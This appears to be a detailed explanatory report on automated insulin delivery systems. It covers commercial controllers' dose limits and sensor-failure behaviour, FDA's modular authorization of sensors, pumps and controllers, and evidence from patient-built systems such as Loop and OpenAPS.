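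Insulet has since relaxed its version of this limit. Its December 2025 software update lets users stay in automated mode after acknowledging the alert, so someone who silences an alarm at night doesn't sleep through the remaining hours without automation. But a user can now also dismiss the alert without investigating and leave the controller running on a bad sensor.

### When the readings are missing or wrong

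The FDA's authorization of Control-IQ requires controllers of this type to keep operating safely when they receive data outside specified bounds or lose contact with another device (Innolitics, 2019). Impossible values are easy to reject, but a reading of 220 in place of 140 is harder to catch because people with diabetes often have a glucose of 220. SmartGuard sometimes prompts the user for a fingerstick, which provides a second measurement from a different device. Checks that rely on the sensor alone cannot catch some errors. For example, hydroxyurea, a drug for cancer and sickle cell disease, makes some sensors read too high, so Tandem tells people who take it not to use Control-IQ.

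When readings stop, most systems return to a preset basal rate, but not immediately. Control-IQ continues to adjust insulin, and can give automatic boluses, for the first 20 minutes. It then returns to the programmed basal rate, capped at 3 units an hour. Omnipod 5 also waits 20 minutes, then gives no more than the programmed basal rate, according to Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology* (2022). OpenAPS sends the pump temporary rates that expire after 30 minutes, so if the controller crashes, the pump returns to its normal schedule on its own.

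A preset rate is a compromise because if Control-IQ has suspended insulin for a predicted low and then loses the sensor signal, basal delivery can resume while glucose is still falling, but stopping insulin indefinitely would be worse. The iLet, a pump from Beta Bionics, has no programmed basal rate. When it loses the sensor signal, it can dose for up to 72 hours from fingerstick values the user enters. After that, it can't deliver any insulin until the sensor reconnects, and ADCES tells users to have another way of taking insulin ready.

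The table compares the main published rules.

| | Control-IQ | Omnipod 5 | SmartGuard | oref0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal target (mg/dL) | 112.5–160, fixed | 100–150, user's choice; 100 only in the US | 100, 110 or 120 | User's choice |
| Automatic correction boluses | 60% of a full correction, at most hourly, up to 6 units | None | As often as every 5 minutes, if glucose is above 120 | None in the original version |
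| Cap on basal rate | Calculated from correction factor, daily insulin and insulin on board | Four times the adaptive baseline | Limits on time at maximum and minimum delivery | Lowest of three ceilings |
| After losing sensor data | Programmed basal rate, up to 3 units an hour | Restricted basal rate | Fixed "Safe Basal", then manual mode | Programmed basal rate |
| Main settings that change automatic dosing | Basal rates, correction factor | Target | Target, active insulin time | Nearly all of them |

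### The same limits inside an optimization

Model predictive control can build caps into the calculation itself. In its basic form, it gives a predicted glucose of 40 below target the same penalty as one of 40 above, which makes little medical sense. Ozaslan, Deshpande and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-MPC Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm Tuned for Pregnancy*, describe a controller that treats the two directions differently. Leaving out a term for rapidly changing glucose, it chooses the planned doses that minimize:

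Σ [(glucose below zone)² + Q × (glucose above zone)²] + Σ [6,500 × (insulin above basal)² + 100 × (insulin below basal)²]

The zone is the acceptable range of glucose, within which the controller applies no penalty. Q changes with insulin on board and how fast glucose is rising or falling. The large asymmetry is in the second sum, where giving 0.1 units more than basal in one five-minute step adds 65 points to the penalty, while giving 0.1 units less adds 1. For comparison, a predicted glucose 8 mg/dL below the zone adds 64 points at each step. The controller therefore requires a much larger predicted improvement in glucose to add insulin than to withhold it, which accounts for the greater danger of lows.

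A penalty only discourages a dose, and if predicted glucose is high enough, the benefit of more insulin will outweigh it. The controller must therefore also obey hard constraints. A dose can't be negative, and during the day it can't exceed four times basal. It must also satisfy:

dose ≤ basal + [(glucose − reference) ÷ correction factor − insulin on board]

If the bracket is negative, the controller treats it as zero, so the maximum dose is the basal dose. The controller plans doses for the next 25 minutes and predicts glucose 45 minutes ahead.

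With a reference of 120 and no insulin on board, the false reading of 220 would make the bracket 2.0 units. The insulin-on-board constraint would permit the whole overdose because it relies on the same false reading. The cap of four times basal would at least slow the delivery. At a basal rate of 1 unit an hour, the 2 extra units would take 40 minutes to deliver.

Ozaslan and colleagues tested their settings on ten virtual patients in 13 scenarios. Making the controller more aggressive for pregnancy raised time in the stricter pregnancy glucose range, 63 to 140, from 70.6% to 80.8%. The abstract lists time below that range as 3.5% with the new settings, but the times in and above the range leave only about 0.9%, so the 3.5% is probably a misprint.

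*Performance of Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm with Moderate Intensity Exercise* (Forlenza, Buckingham and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a related controller on people. The algorithm predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead and penalizes departures from both the glucose target and the preset basal rate. Twelve adults used it for 54 hours in a hotel and exercised on two afternoons. Their glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.4% of the time, and they had no lows overnight. But eight of the twelve had at least one fingerstick reading below 70, and staff treated lows with carbohydrate 15 times.

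### What caps cost, and who can change them

When the sensor is right, the same limits keep glucose high for longer. If glucose really is 220 in the earlier example, 1.2 units bring it down to 160 instead of 120. From 300, the 60% rule gives about 2.2 units and leaves the person at 192, still out of range, and they must wait an hour for another automatic bolus. Cambridge University Hospitals warn that Control-IQ works well when glucose is stable but responds less well to rapid changes from exercise or food. A cautious target also reduces time in range. In Insulet's simulation, people spent 20.8 percentage points less time in range with a target of 150 than with 100, or about five hours less a day.

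Omnipod's changing limit on automatic insulin delivery causes the most trouble for people who often skip meal boluses. Their recorded daily insulin can fall below what they need, which lowers both the baseline and the maximum automatic rate. As a result, the people who rely most on the controller to lower high glucose may get the weakest response.

Some users get around the caps. ADCES warns SmartGuard users not to enter "fake carbs", meaning food they haven't eaten, to get more insulin, and warns iLet users not to announce meals to treat high blood sugar. Either trick can cause low blood sugar. SmartGuard users can't override the bolus that the calculator suggests, and iLet users can't give themselves a bolus at all, but Control-IQ users can add a manual bolus after an automatic dose.

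Users and clinicians can also weaken a cap through ordinary settings. Tandem Diabetes Care's *Correction Factor* (2026) describes the correction factor as the setting with the greatest effect on average glucose in Control-IQ+, because it influences basal insulin, automatic boluses and manual boluses. The 60% rule applies to the correction calculated from this setting. If one unit actually lowers the glucose of the person in the example by 50 mg/dL but they enter 30, the full correction becomes 3.3 units, and 60% of that is 2.0. This is the same dose they would get with the accurate setting and no cap, so the false reading again takes them to 40 mg/dL.

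The pump's own limits apply to automatic delivery on some systems but not others. Omnipod 5 has a "Max Basal" setting, but changing it after setup has no effect on the automatic algorithm. On the twiist pump, which runs an algorithm called Loop, the maximum basal rate does limit automatic delivery, and ADCES recommends setting it to five times the wearer's highest basal rate. Someone who switches from twiist to Omnipod 5 could easily believe that changing Max Basal still limits automatic delivery.

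The manufacturer and FDA also limit who may use the system. In 2019, Control-IQ required users to take at least 10 units of insulin a day and weigh at least 55 pounds. By April 2026, the minimums for Control-IQ+ were 5 units and 20 pounds, according to Innolitics' *Control-IQ+ technology* (2026).

### Controllers that learn

Several commercial controllers learn in a narrow sense. Omnipod 5 updates its baseline, and the iLet starts from body weight alone and adapts to the user's daily patterns. FDA's August 2025 summary for SmartGuard, reproduced in Innolitics (2025), describes algorithms that "autonomously and continually adapt" to each person's insulin needs. It also describes several layers of safeguards against giving too much or too little insulin, but doesn't give their thresholds.

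In reinforcement learning, the software tries out doses, receives a score for the resulting glucose levels and gradually develops its own dosing rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* trained and tested such a controller entirely on simulated patients, since learning from overdoses in real people would be unacceptable. The controller is a neural network with so many weights that engineers can't inspect it as they could a formula with a few terms, though they can test how it responds to many situations.

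One way to contain such a controller is to put a separate, simpler program between it and the pump. Bertachi, Biagi and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Rule-Based Algorithm to Tune Insulin-on-Board Constraints*, work with a design called SAFE, which restricts how much insulin may be active in the body whatever the main controller requests. They adjust the limit in real time, with different rules for fasting and for the hours after a meal, because a limit strict enough for the night would block insulin that a person needs after lunch. Their main controller is not a learned one, but the same check could work with a neural network:

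delivered dose = the smallest of (requested dose, rate cap, insulin-on-board cap)

The safety layer works without information about how the controller calculated the requested dose, so errors in the controller's code or training don't affect it. Sensor errors can still affect both programs if they use the same readings. The safety layer can't help when a learned controller gives too little insulin, because it can only reduce a dose.

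At least one neural network has dosed insulin in people. Boris Kovatchev's group at the University of Virginia trained a network to imitate the group's predictive controller, then compared the two in a crossover trial published in 2024. Fifteen adults used each for about 20 hours in a hotel. Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the original. The trial was far too short to reveal rare failures. Imitation is also easier to check than reinforcement learning, which produces a dosing rule with no original to compare it against. Here, the researchers could give both controllers the same inputs and check that the doses matched.

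## How did US regulators come to approve sensor, pump and controller separately?

FDA approved the MiniMed 670G as one product, made up of a Medtronic sensor, a Medtronic pump and a Medtronic controller. A wearer who preferred another company's sensor could not use it with the 670G, and Medtronic had to go back to FDA before changing any part in a way that affected safety or effectiveness. Between March 2018 and December 2019, FDA created a separate device type for each part, so that companies could submit the parts individually and combine them afterwards:

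- An integrated continuous glucose monitor (iCGM) is a sensor that can send its readings to other devices, including automated dosing systems. The first was the Dexcom G6, which FDA authorized on March 27, 2018.
- An alternate controller enabled (ACE) pump can take dosing commands from a separate controller. The first was Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2, on February 14, 2019.
- An interoperable automated glycemic controller (iAGC) is the software that turns readings into commands. The first was Tandem's Control-IQ, on December 13, 2019.

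Three sensors, three pumps and three controllers can form 27 different systems, so reviewing the nine parts separately takes much less work than reviewing every system. Someone still has to check that the parts work together, and FDA gave most of that job to the controller's manufacturer.

### The route out of the highest-risk class

US law sorts medical devices into three risk classes. Any type of device that companies were not selling before May 28, 1976 starts in class III, the highest, whatever its actual risk. It then needs premarket approval, the full review that the 670G went through, unless FDA moves it to a lower class. Early glucose sensors took that route too, according to AJMC's *FDA approves Dexcom G6, streamlines review for similar interoperable CGMs*. When FDA authorized the t:slim X2, it explained that it had previously either cleared pumps on their own as moderate-risk (class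 II) devices or approved them in class III as part of a single predefined system.

Through De Novo classification, a company can ask FDA to put a new type of device in a lower class. Under the test in FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022), to put a type in class II, FDA must find that its general rules for devices are not enough, but that extra requirements for that type, called special controls, would make it reasonably safe and effective. The decision covers the whole type, so the next company needs neither premarket approval nor its own De Novo request. It can use the 510(k) route, in which it shows that its product meets the special controls and is "substantially equivalent" to one that FDA has already cleared, known as the predicate.

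FDA has 120 days by law to decide a De Novo request. It took 109 calendar days for the G6, 108 for the pump and 151 for Control-IQ. Scott Gottlieb, then FDA's commissioner, said that patients had asked to be able to customize their devices. Healio's *FDA authorizes marketing of first interoperable insulin dosing controller* (2019) reports that Tim Stenzel, the official responsible for diabetes devices, stressed the shorter route for later controllers.

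A 510(k) clearance can take longer than a premarket approval. FDA took 249 days to clear DBLG2, a phone-app controller from the French company Diabeloop, which revised its summary several times to answer deficiencies FDA had raised. Premarket approval of Medtronic's 670G took 104 days, although FDA had been meeting with the company for three years by then.

The bigger reduction in work comes from needing less new evidence. Medtronic ran no new clinical studies for its January 2026 clearance of SmartGuard, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. FDA relied on trials from its earlier approvals of the same algorithm inside the MiniMed 780G. The same dosing software is therefore class III as part of a fixed system and class II as an interchangeable part, so its class is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

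### How accurate a sensor must be

To qualify as an iCGM, a sensor must meet the numerical minimums in FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). The company compares sensor readings with laboratory tests of blood drawn at the same time and calculates the share that came close enough. FDA applies its minimum to the lower 95% confidence bound on that share, which makes it harder to pass by luck in a small study. The table shows the minimums for adults and the G6's results, as Innolitics reports them.

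| Sensor reading (mg/dL) | Maximum difference from blood value | Lower bound must exceed | Dexcom G6 lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | 15 mg/dL | 85% | 85.4% |
| 70–180 | 15% | 70% | 71.4% |
| Above 180 | 15% | 80% | 82.8% |
| Below 70 | 40 mg/dL | 98% | 98.6% |
| 70–180 | 40% | 99% | 99.1% |
| Above 180 | 40% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Any | 20% | 87% | 88.2% |

Of the G6's readings below 70 mg/dL, 88.5% were within 15 mg/dL of the true value, and the lower confidence bound exceeded FDA's minimum by 0.4 percentage points. FDA wrote these minimums while it was reviewing the G6, so the close fit is probably not a coincidence. In effect, the G6's performance became the minimum for later sensors. That minimum still allows clinically important errors. A reading of 60 counts as accurate if true glucose is anywhere from 45, which is seriously low, to 75, which is normal.

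The study must contain no sensor reading below 70 mg/dL with a matching blood value above 180, and no reading above 180 with a matching value below 70. FDA also limits errors in direction, because controllers act on trends. The sensor may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dL a minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, or the reverse, in no more than 1% of readings. Companies must also show that common drugs and foods don't distort the readings too much, that gaps in the data are not long enough to disrupt a connected device, and that nobody can use a sensor past its rated life.

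The false reading from the previous section, 220 when true glucose is 140, is 57% too high. The floor allows errors of more than 40% in just under 1% of readings above 180. Someone who spends a quarter of the day above 180 gets about 72 such readings a day, so a sensor that barely passed could be off by more than 40% about twice every three days. At the G6's rate of 0.1%, an error that large would occur about once every two weeks.

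Persistent errors are more dangerous than scattered ones, but under the minimum accuracy requirements each reading counts separately, so twelve errors in a row count the same as twelve isolated ones.

### Permission to inform a person, or to drive a pump

Not every iCGM may feed a controller. FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database has a category of iCGM "not for use with automated insulin delivery systems", with six clearances for Abbott and two for Bigfoot Biomedical. Wearers can use these sensors in place of fingersticks and connect them to other devices, but only where the user controls the treatment decision. FDA puts other Abbott sensors, along with Dexcom's, in the category that may drive automated dosing. It has also cleared sensors in narrower categories, including the Dexcom G6 Pro in 2019 for use under a professional's direction and a version of the G6 in 2021 for "non-intensive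 diabetes management".

The 670G had the opposite arrangement, in which the controller could dose from the sensor but the wearer was not supposed to. FDA had reviewed that sensor and controller together, whereas an iCGM for automated dosing may be connected to any of several controllers, including some that give boluses. A person can also compare a reading with their symptoms, which a controller can't do. The G6's instructions tell users not to make treatment decisions from the sensor when the two don't match.

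FDA grades controllers in a similar way, using two product codes that keep the old distinction between withholding insulin and adding it. One code covers software that may only suspend or resume insulin, and the other covers software that may increase or reduce it. Medtronic has clearances under both, for Predictive Low Glucose and SmartGuard, which run on the same pump.

### What pumps and controllers must do

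FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) lets the manufacturer write its own specifications, rather than setting a minimum accuracy as FDA does for the sensor. The manufacturer must test enough pumps to show how much they vary and publish the results on the label, including those of the worst-performing pump. The pump must also detect hazards such as a blocked tube within a clinically relevant time.

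Letting an external controller command the pump creates new risks. A command could conflict with one already in the pump, or the connection could fail halfway through. FDA therefore requires the pump to keep treatment safe when communication stops and when it resumes, for example by returning to a preprogrammed rate. Manufacturers have to test what happens to commands, blockages and malfunctions during the interruption. The pump must also record all the drug it delivers, every command and confirmation, malfunctions, alarms and users' responses to them, and each loss or return of the connection.

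The controller must likewise pair securely with the other devices, exchange information such as battery level and sensor life with them, and log its commands, the confirmations it receives, faults, alarms and connection changes. It may take glucose readings only from an iCGM and send commands only to an ACE pump, unless FDA decides that another device is suitable. Under this exception, SmartGuard also works with Medtronic sensors outside the iCGM category.

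The manufacturer must run a human factors study, which tests whether the intended users can operate the device safely. Diabeloop's study had 34 participants in a simulated setting in Cincinnati. The label must name the compatible insulins and the exact compatible combinations of devices, so users cannot connect any sensor to any pump even though the controller is called "interoperable". The label must also warn against use by children unless there is evidence that they can use the controller safely.

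FDA has set numerical floors for sensors but no comparable number for the controller's dosing, such as a maximum share of time below 70 mg/dL. It asks for clinical performance that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA", a phrase that recurs throughout the order. A fixed number would be hard to set because time below range also depends on the wearer's meals, exercise and settings, whereas a laboratory can check a glucose reading. But FDA's wording leaves much of the standard to reviewers' judgment, and outsiders can't easily tell how strict they have been.

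### The systems FDA has authorized

Innolitics' *QJI · Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* lists 20 authorizations from December 2019 to April 2026, for controllers from eight companies. All but the first went through the 510(k) process.

| Company | Controller | First authorization | Latest in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem Diabetes Care | Control-IQ, now Control-IQ+ | December 2019 | April 2026 |
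| Insulet | SmartAdjust, now Omnipod 5 algorithm | January 2022 | December 2025 |
| Tidepool | Tidepool Loop | January 2023 | January 2023 |
| Beta Bionics | iLet Dosing Decision Software | May 2023 | September 2023 |
| DEKA | DEKA Loop | March 2024 | March 2024 |
| CamDiab | CamAPS FX | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Medtronic | SmartGuard | August 2025 | February 2026 |
| Diabeloop | DBLG2 | December 2025 | December 2025 |

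FDA had approved Medtronic's earlier closed-loop systems as fixed systems, but the company joined the modular scheme in 2025. FDA cleared the 780G as an ACE pump on July 1 (510k Database, *K251032 MiniMed 780G insulin pump*) and SmartGuard as a controller eight weeks later. It also cleared Tandem's Mobi pump in November 2025, after 44 days (510k Database, *K253074 Tandem Mobi insulin pump with interoperable technology*), and the iLet pump in April 2026. Insulet's Omnipod 5 received its latest controller clearance in December 2025.

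Several controllers now also treat type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin and some people eventually need injections or a pump. Control-IQ+ gained this use for adults in February 2025, according to Innolitics, and SmartGuard gained it in January 2026. Medtronic's study supporting SmartGuard had two phases. Glucose was in range 80.9% of the time for the 95 adults in one phase and 85.4% of the time for the 302 adults in the other. In its summary for FDA, Medtronic reported no serious harm from the device, but the study had no control group.

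Evidence for one use can also support clearance for wider use. In May 2025, FDA cleared Control-IQ+ to work with Lyumjev, a faster insulin. Tandem had tested the combination for 13 weeks in 179 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 6 and over. The clearance also covers younger children and adults with type 2 diabetes. FDA's special controls allow a clinical justification in place of data for each insulin. Tandem compared the trial's rates of severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis with those in a registry of clinic patients. The comparison was fairly easy to pass because everyone in the trial had already used Control-IQ.

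Substantial equivalence can also cover considerable differences between devices. FDA cleared DBLG2 with Tidepool Loop as its predicate, although DBLG2 has a module that learns from the wearer's history and adjusts its own settings for meals, corrections and basal insulin. The comparison of the two devices lists no such module for Tidepool Loop. Diabeloop argued that the two had equivalent risks, and also submitted about 16,900 patient-weeks of data from six trials, or some 325 person-years, compared with about 31 person-years in the 670G's main study.

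### Agreeing on changes in advance

A company normally needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a predetermined change control plan, FDA reviews planned changes and the tests for them in advance. The company can then make those changes without another filing if it follows the plan. It breaks the law if it departs from the plan in a way that could significantly affect safety, unless it files again.

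At least three companies have had such a plan for a controller, and the plans differ widely in scope. Tandem's, from May 2025, covered only labels. Once FDA clears a compatible pump for another insulin, Tandem can add that insulin to the controller's instructions. FDA lists no authorized plan with its April 2026 clearance of Control-IQ+. Diabeloop says its plan lets it add new pumps and sensors without another 510(k), according to Indian Pharma Post's *Diabeloop bags FDA nod for DBLG2*.

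Medtronic's plan is the best documented. To add a sensor to SmartGuard, the company first checks that it meets the minimum specifications the FDA has agreed to. It then runs the controller with that sensor on virtual patients. If the results meet criteria set in advance, engineers connect the sensor to the software and test the combination. Medtronic used the plan to test Abbott's Instinct sensor and a new version of its own pump. If a sensor maker later changes its product, Medtronic has to check the sensor again and tell users if it is no longer compatible.

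In 2008, the FDA let simulation replace animal studies before a human trial. Here it can replace a new human trial, so it matters more how closely the virtual patients and simulated sensor errors match real ones. Medtronic compared the virtual patients with participants in its clinical studies and found equivalent results for time in range and several other measures.

A later filing in 2026 extended the plan to the controller's own code. FDA's *Special 510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes updates to Medtronic's phone app and SmartGuard software "to support therapy transfer between two pump reusables", meaning to move treatment from one pump unit to another. At least one insulin controller therefore has a pre-agreed plan for software changes, but that stated purpose is far from permission to rewrite the dosing rule. A controller does not need a plan to adapt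 to its wearer, because the software FDA cleared already includes the method of adapting.

### Europe, and the question of who answers for harm

The European Union has no central equivalent of FDA for devices. Companies obtain a CE mark, usually after a review by a notified body, an independent organization that a national government has designated. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop systems in EU class III, a higher risk class than FDA now gives the separate parts. But the EU publishes less about what each part must achieve, and the regulation sets no numerical minimum for glucose sensor accuracy.

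Dividing a system among companies could also divide the responsibility for it. Medtronic made the sensor, controller and pump in the 670G. Suppose instead that one company's sensor reads far too high, a second company's controller orders a correction dose, and a third company's pump delivers it, causing the wearer to have a seizure. The sensor maker can answer that its product met the minimum accuracy requirements, which allow occasional large errors. The controller maker can show that the dose was right for the reading, and the pump maker can show that its pump delivered the dose correctly.

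FDA anticipated part of this problem. Its pump order lists the inability to find the source of a dosing error as a risk in itself, and requires the logs to address it. The controller's manufacturer must also have a plan for which of the companies involved will report harm, handle complaints and conduct investigations. Medtronic's approach to outside sensor makers also covers contracts, quality agreements and data exchange. These arrangements should prevent a wearer's complaint from going unreported because each company assumes another will report it.

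These rules are more useful for establishing what the devices did than for deciding who should pay. The duties FDA lists do not include compensation. The minimum log contents for the pump and the controller also do not include the glucose readings behind each dose. Proving that the sensor was wrong takes a blood test from about the same time, even when the record of readings is complete.

It is less common for the sensor, pump and controller to come from three different companies than the modular scheme suggests. Tandem, Insulet, Medtronic, Beta Bionics and DEKA each make both a controller and a pump, and Medtronic also sells its own sensors. The problem is worst for Tidepool, CamDiab and Diabeloop, which supply only the software and depend on other companies' sensors and pumps.

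## What happened when patients built their own systems?

Tidepool's controller started as software that people with diabetes and their families wrote for themselves. Some of them began to organize in 2013, three years before FDA approved the 670G, under the slogan #WeAreNotWaiting. They wanted to reduce the burden of type 1 diabetes on patients and families, especially at night, according to *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems*. By 2015 they had two working closed loops, OpenAPS (the rule-based design described earlier) and Loop (an iPhone app by Nate Racklyeft, Pete Schwamb and other volunteers). Developers later moved the OpenAPS algorithm onto phones, as AndroidAPS for Android and Trio for the iPhone.

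Loop predicts glucose by adding up the expected effects of food and insulin. It then adjusts the prediction for the current trend and the error in its recent predictions. Like the 670G, it usually changed only the basal rate and left meal boluses to the user.

Patient-built systems needed a pump that accepted outside commands. Some older Medtronic pumps did so because their wireless link, meant for accessories such as remote controls, was poorly secured. OpenAPS users ran the algorithm on a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi. Loop users carried a RileyLink, a device that translated between the phone's Bluetooth and the pump's radio frequency. Loop also began supporting Insulet's Omnipod pump in April 2019, after months of testing by volunteers.

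Weak security that lets owners control a pump with their own software could also let a stranger control it. AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019) reports that FDA announced a recall of certain MiniMed pumps in June 2019 over the security of their wireless communication. FDA knew of no confirmed harm, but it advised users to switch to better-protected models. That was sensible advice for most wearers, but anyone running a home-built loop on one of these pumps risked losing the automation by switching.

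By February 2020, an estimated 9,000 people at most were using Loop, a home-built system, based on RileyLink orders. *Initiation of Hybrid Closed‐Loop Artificial Pancreas System Improves Glycemic Control* lists the main commercial systems and notes that none is on sale in China, so patients and hospitals there depend on open-source ones, most often AndroidAPS.

### Code that users can read and change

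Many commercial dosing algorithms are trade secrets, but anyone can read an open-source system's code and the public list of its known faults and fixes. Most users cannot check the code themselves, so they rely on the few volunteers who do.

Lal and colleagues write that OpenAPS also gives users more adjustable parameters than any other automated system, and that ideally the person tuning them would understand diabetes physiology, the algorithm and how people interact with machines. Few specialists understand all three. OpenAPS has no company helpline, so users take their problems to online forums.

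Some of this freedom was dangerous. *Tidepool Loop v1.0* (DiSimone, 2019), a planning document that Tidepool prepared for FDA, lists features of the home-built Loop that the company meant to remove. One was an insulin model that let users assume insulin lasts only two hours, which makes the controller ignore insulin that is still working. Another was a link to the iPhone's health records, through which Loop could mistake an entry in a food-tracking app for a meal announcement and deliver insulin the user didn't intend to take. Loop's instructions also offered nine common changes to the code itself, and whoever builds one of these systems is responsible for all such choices.

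### The overdose behind FDA's warning

In May 2019, FDA warned patients and clinicians against unauthorized diabetes devices and untested combinations of devices after receiving a report of an insulin overdose that needed medical attention. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) describes how the overdose happened. The patient used an FDA-authorized glucose sensor, but an unauthorized device converted the sensor's signal to glucose values with its own algorithm and sent them to an unauthorized dosing system. That system gave too much insulin in response to repeated false high readings. FDA could not tell whether the glucose values were already wrong when they were sent to the dosing system or whether the dosing software had misread the signal.

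Simple dose limits handle this kind of persistent sensor error badly. The FDA's accuracy tests for the sensor no longer applied, because the patient had replaced the software that turns the sensor's signal into a number. But a single report, with no count of users or of similar events, cannot show how often this happens or whether commercial systems are safer.

The FDA acknowledged that people build such systems out of personal preference or to save money, but said it was concerned that they "may not fully be aware of the risks". It recommended using only reviewed devices and promised to keep simplifying the route to authorization.

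### What the studies of users found

FDA had also helped plan a study of the kind of system it was warning about. Tidepool's published regulatory correspondence records a meeting with FDA in August 2018 about the protocol for an observational study of Loop. The study recruited participants from January to August 2019, so FDA issued its warning during recruitment.

*A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 new users in the United States, aged 1 to 71, for six months. They set up Loop on their own or with the community's instructions, and the researchers gave no guidance on using it. Participants uploaded their data, mailed in blood samples and answered weekly questions about serious problems.

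Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, a gain of about an hour and a half a day, and HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.5%. Time below 54 mg/dL was already low and fell slightly. No one had a confirmed case of ketoacidosis. Thirty-five people had a total of 51 severe lows, in which they were too impaired to treat themselves. Five of these involved a seizure or loss of consciousness.

That comes to 18.7 severe lows per 100 person-years, against 181 in the three months before the study. This roughly tenfold drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants recalled the earlier episodes, while the researchers reviewed each later one and counted it only if the description met their definition. In addition, 29 people, about 5% of the group, accounted for roughly two-thirds of the 247 earlier episodes. The share of people who had a severe low, which is less sensitive to a few people's faulty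 recall, fell from 18% in the three months before Loop to 5% in the first three months of use. That is still a large drop, although some of it could be due to people starting Loop after an unusually bad spell.

The rate during the study was also higher than in trials of commercial systems. Lum and colleagues suggest that asking participants every week may have caught more episodes, that the other trials supervised their participants closely, or that these users were already at higher risk. The study had no control group, so it can't separate these explanations.

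The participants weren't typical either. Seventy percent of those who gave their household income reported at least $100,000 a year, and the average HbA1c was already below 7%, the usual goal. The researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they sent too little data. If people who struggled with Loop were more likely to stop sending data, the results are too favorable.

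A 2022 trial by Burnside and colleagues included the control group that earlier evidence lacked. According to *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes*, participants at four sites in New Zealand were randomly assigned to 24 weeks on either an open-source algorithm run from a phone or a pump and sensor without automated dosing. The algorithm came from OpenAPS. Lal and colleagues call the result "compelling evidence" of safety and effectiveness, though Dana Lewis of OpenAPS co-wrote both the trial report and their review. The trial shows what automation adds to a pump and sensor, but not how OpenAPS compares with a commercial closed loop. Because the trial was run through clinics, it also reveals little about people who assemble the system alone.

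There is less evidence on how patient-built systems compare with commercial ones. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a randomized crossover trial of AndroidAPS in which 20 adults reached glucose levels similar to those in studies of commercial systems. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) reports a retrospective study of young people in British Columbia, in which glucose control was similar with open-source systems and with Tandem's. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and the British Columbia study was not randomized.

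### From Loop to a cleared product

Howard Look, whose child has type 1 diabetes, founded the nonprofit Tidepool in 2013. In 2018 Tidepool set out to produce a version of Loop that people could get by prescription instead of building it themselves. It applied to the FDA in December 2020, according to DiMe's *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey*, and received clearance on January 23, 2023. The review took 767 days, about three times as long as Diabeloop's.

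Tidepool let users adjust the settings within limits. According to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, users can choose a target range between 87 and 180 mg/dL, with a warning outside 100–115. They also choose a safety limit between 67 and 110. If current or predicted glucose is below that limit, the app suspends insulin and won't recommend a bolus. Control-IQ, the device to which Tidepool claimed equivalence, has a fixed target but gives correction boluses by itself, whereas Tidepool Loop only recommends them and waits for the user to confirm.

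FDA clearance changed the code's regulatory status more than it changed the settings. The code is still public, and anyone may copy and modify it. But Tidepool can't make a significant change to the dosing algorithm in its own product without going back to the FDA, as Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues (2023) explain in *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop following clearance in the United States?* Tidepool also had to do work that a volunteer project can skip. It analyzed hazards, hired outsiders to try to break into the software, ran more than 2,900 automated tests on every new build, and watched 51 people use the app in a simulated setting. Like other controller makers, it had to plan for complaints and injury reports.

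The FDA accepted the study of home-built Loop as clinical evidence, so Tidepool did not have to run a new trial. But many participants were too young for the new product or had used insulins or settings it would not allow. Only 175 were at least six years old, used an approved insulin and stayed within Tidepool's limits at least 90% of the time.

| | New users in Lum and colleagues | Users who matched Tidepool Loop's limits |
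|---|---|---|
| Participants | 558 | 175 |
| Time in range, before and during use | 67%, 73% | 62%, 70% |
| HbA1c, before and after six months | 6.8%, 6.5% | 7.1%, 6.7% |
| Severe lows per 100 person-years, before and during use | 181, 18.7 | 192, 42.3 |

The smaller group had severe lows at more than twice the rate of the larger one. This doesn't mean the limits caused harm, since the smaller group's 23 episodes happened to only about 14 people, and one or two of those people could have shifted the rate a lot. There was little evidence on the product as cleared, since the smaller group's rate implies about 54 person-years of use, compared with 483 in the whole study.

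Reviewers attributed one of the 23 episodes to Loop. The total number of episodes is more informative than the number attributed to the software, because Tidepool's own staff took part in the reviews and it is hard to tell whether a controller or a misjudged meal dose caused low blood sugar.

The FDA had the same doubt about the small group. It cleared the app but said it would order a safety study after launch, because it was uncertain how the system would perform in a broader population.

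Although its controller had been cleared, Tidepool could not yet launch the app because no manufacturer had a cleared pump compatible with it. When FDA cleared a second version of the algorithm in March 2024, the app was still not on sale and the safety study had not begun.

That second version was DEKA Loop. The engineering company DEKA rewrote Tidepool's code in another programming language and put it inside its own pump. To avoid a new clinical trial, it had to show that the two programs behaved identically. FDA's decision summary describes about a million simulated days of random meals, exercise, sensor errors and other events. The two programs gave equivalent results on 99.76% of those days. DEKA traced the mismatches on the other 2,400 or so days to tiny rounding differences between the two processors, which occasionally pushed a number across a threshold.

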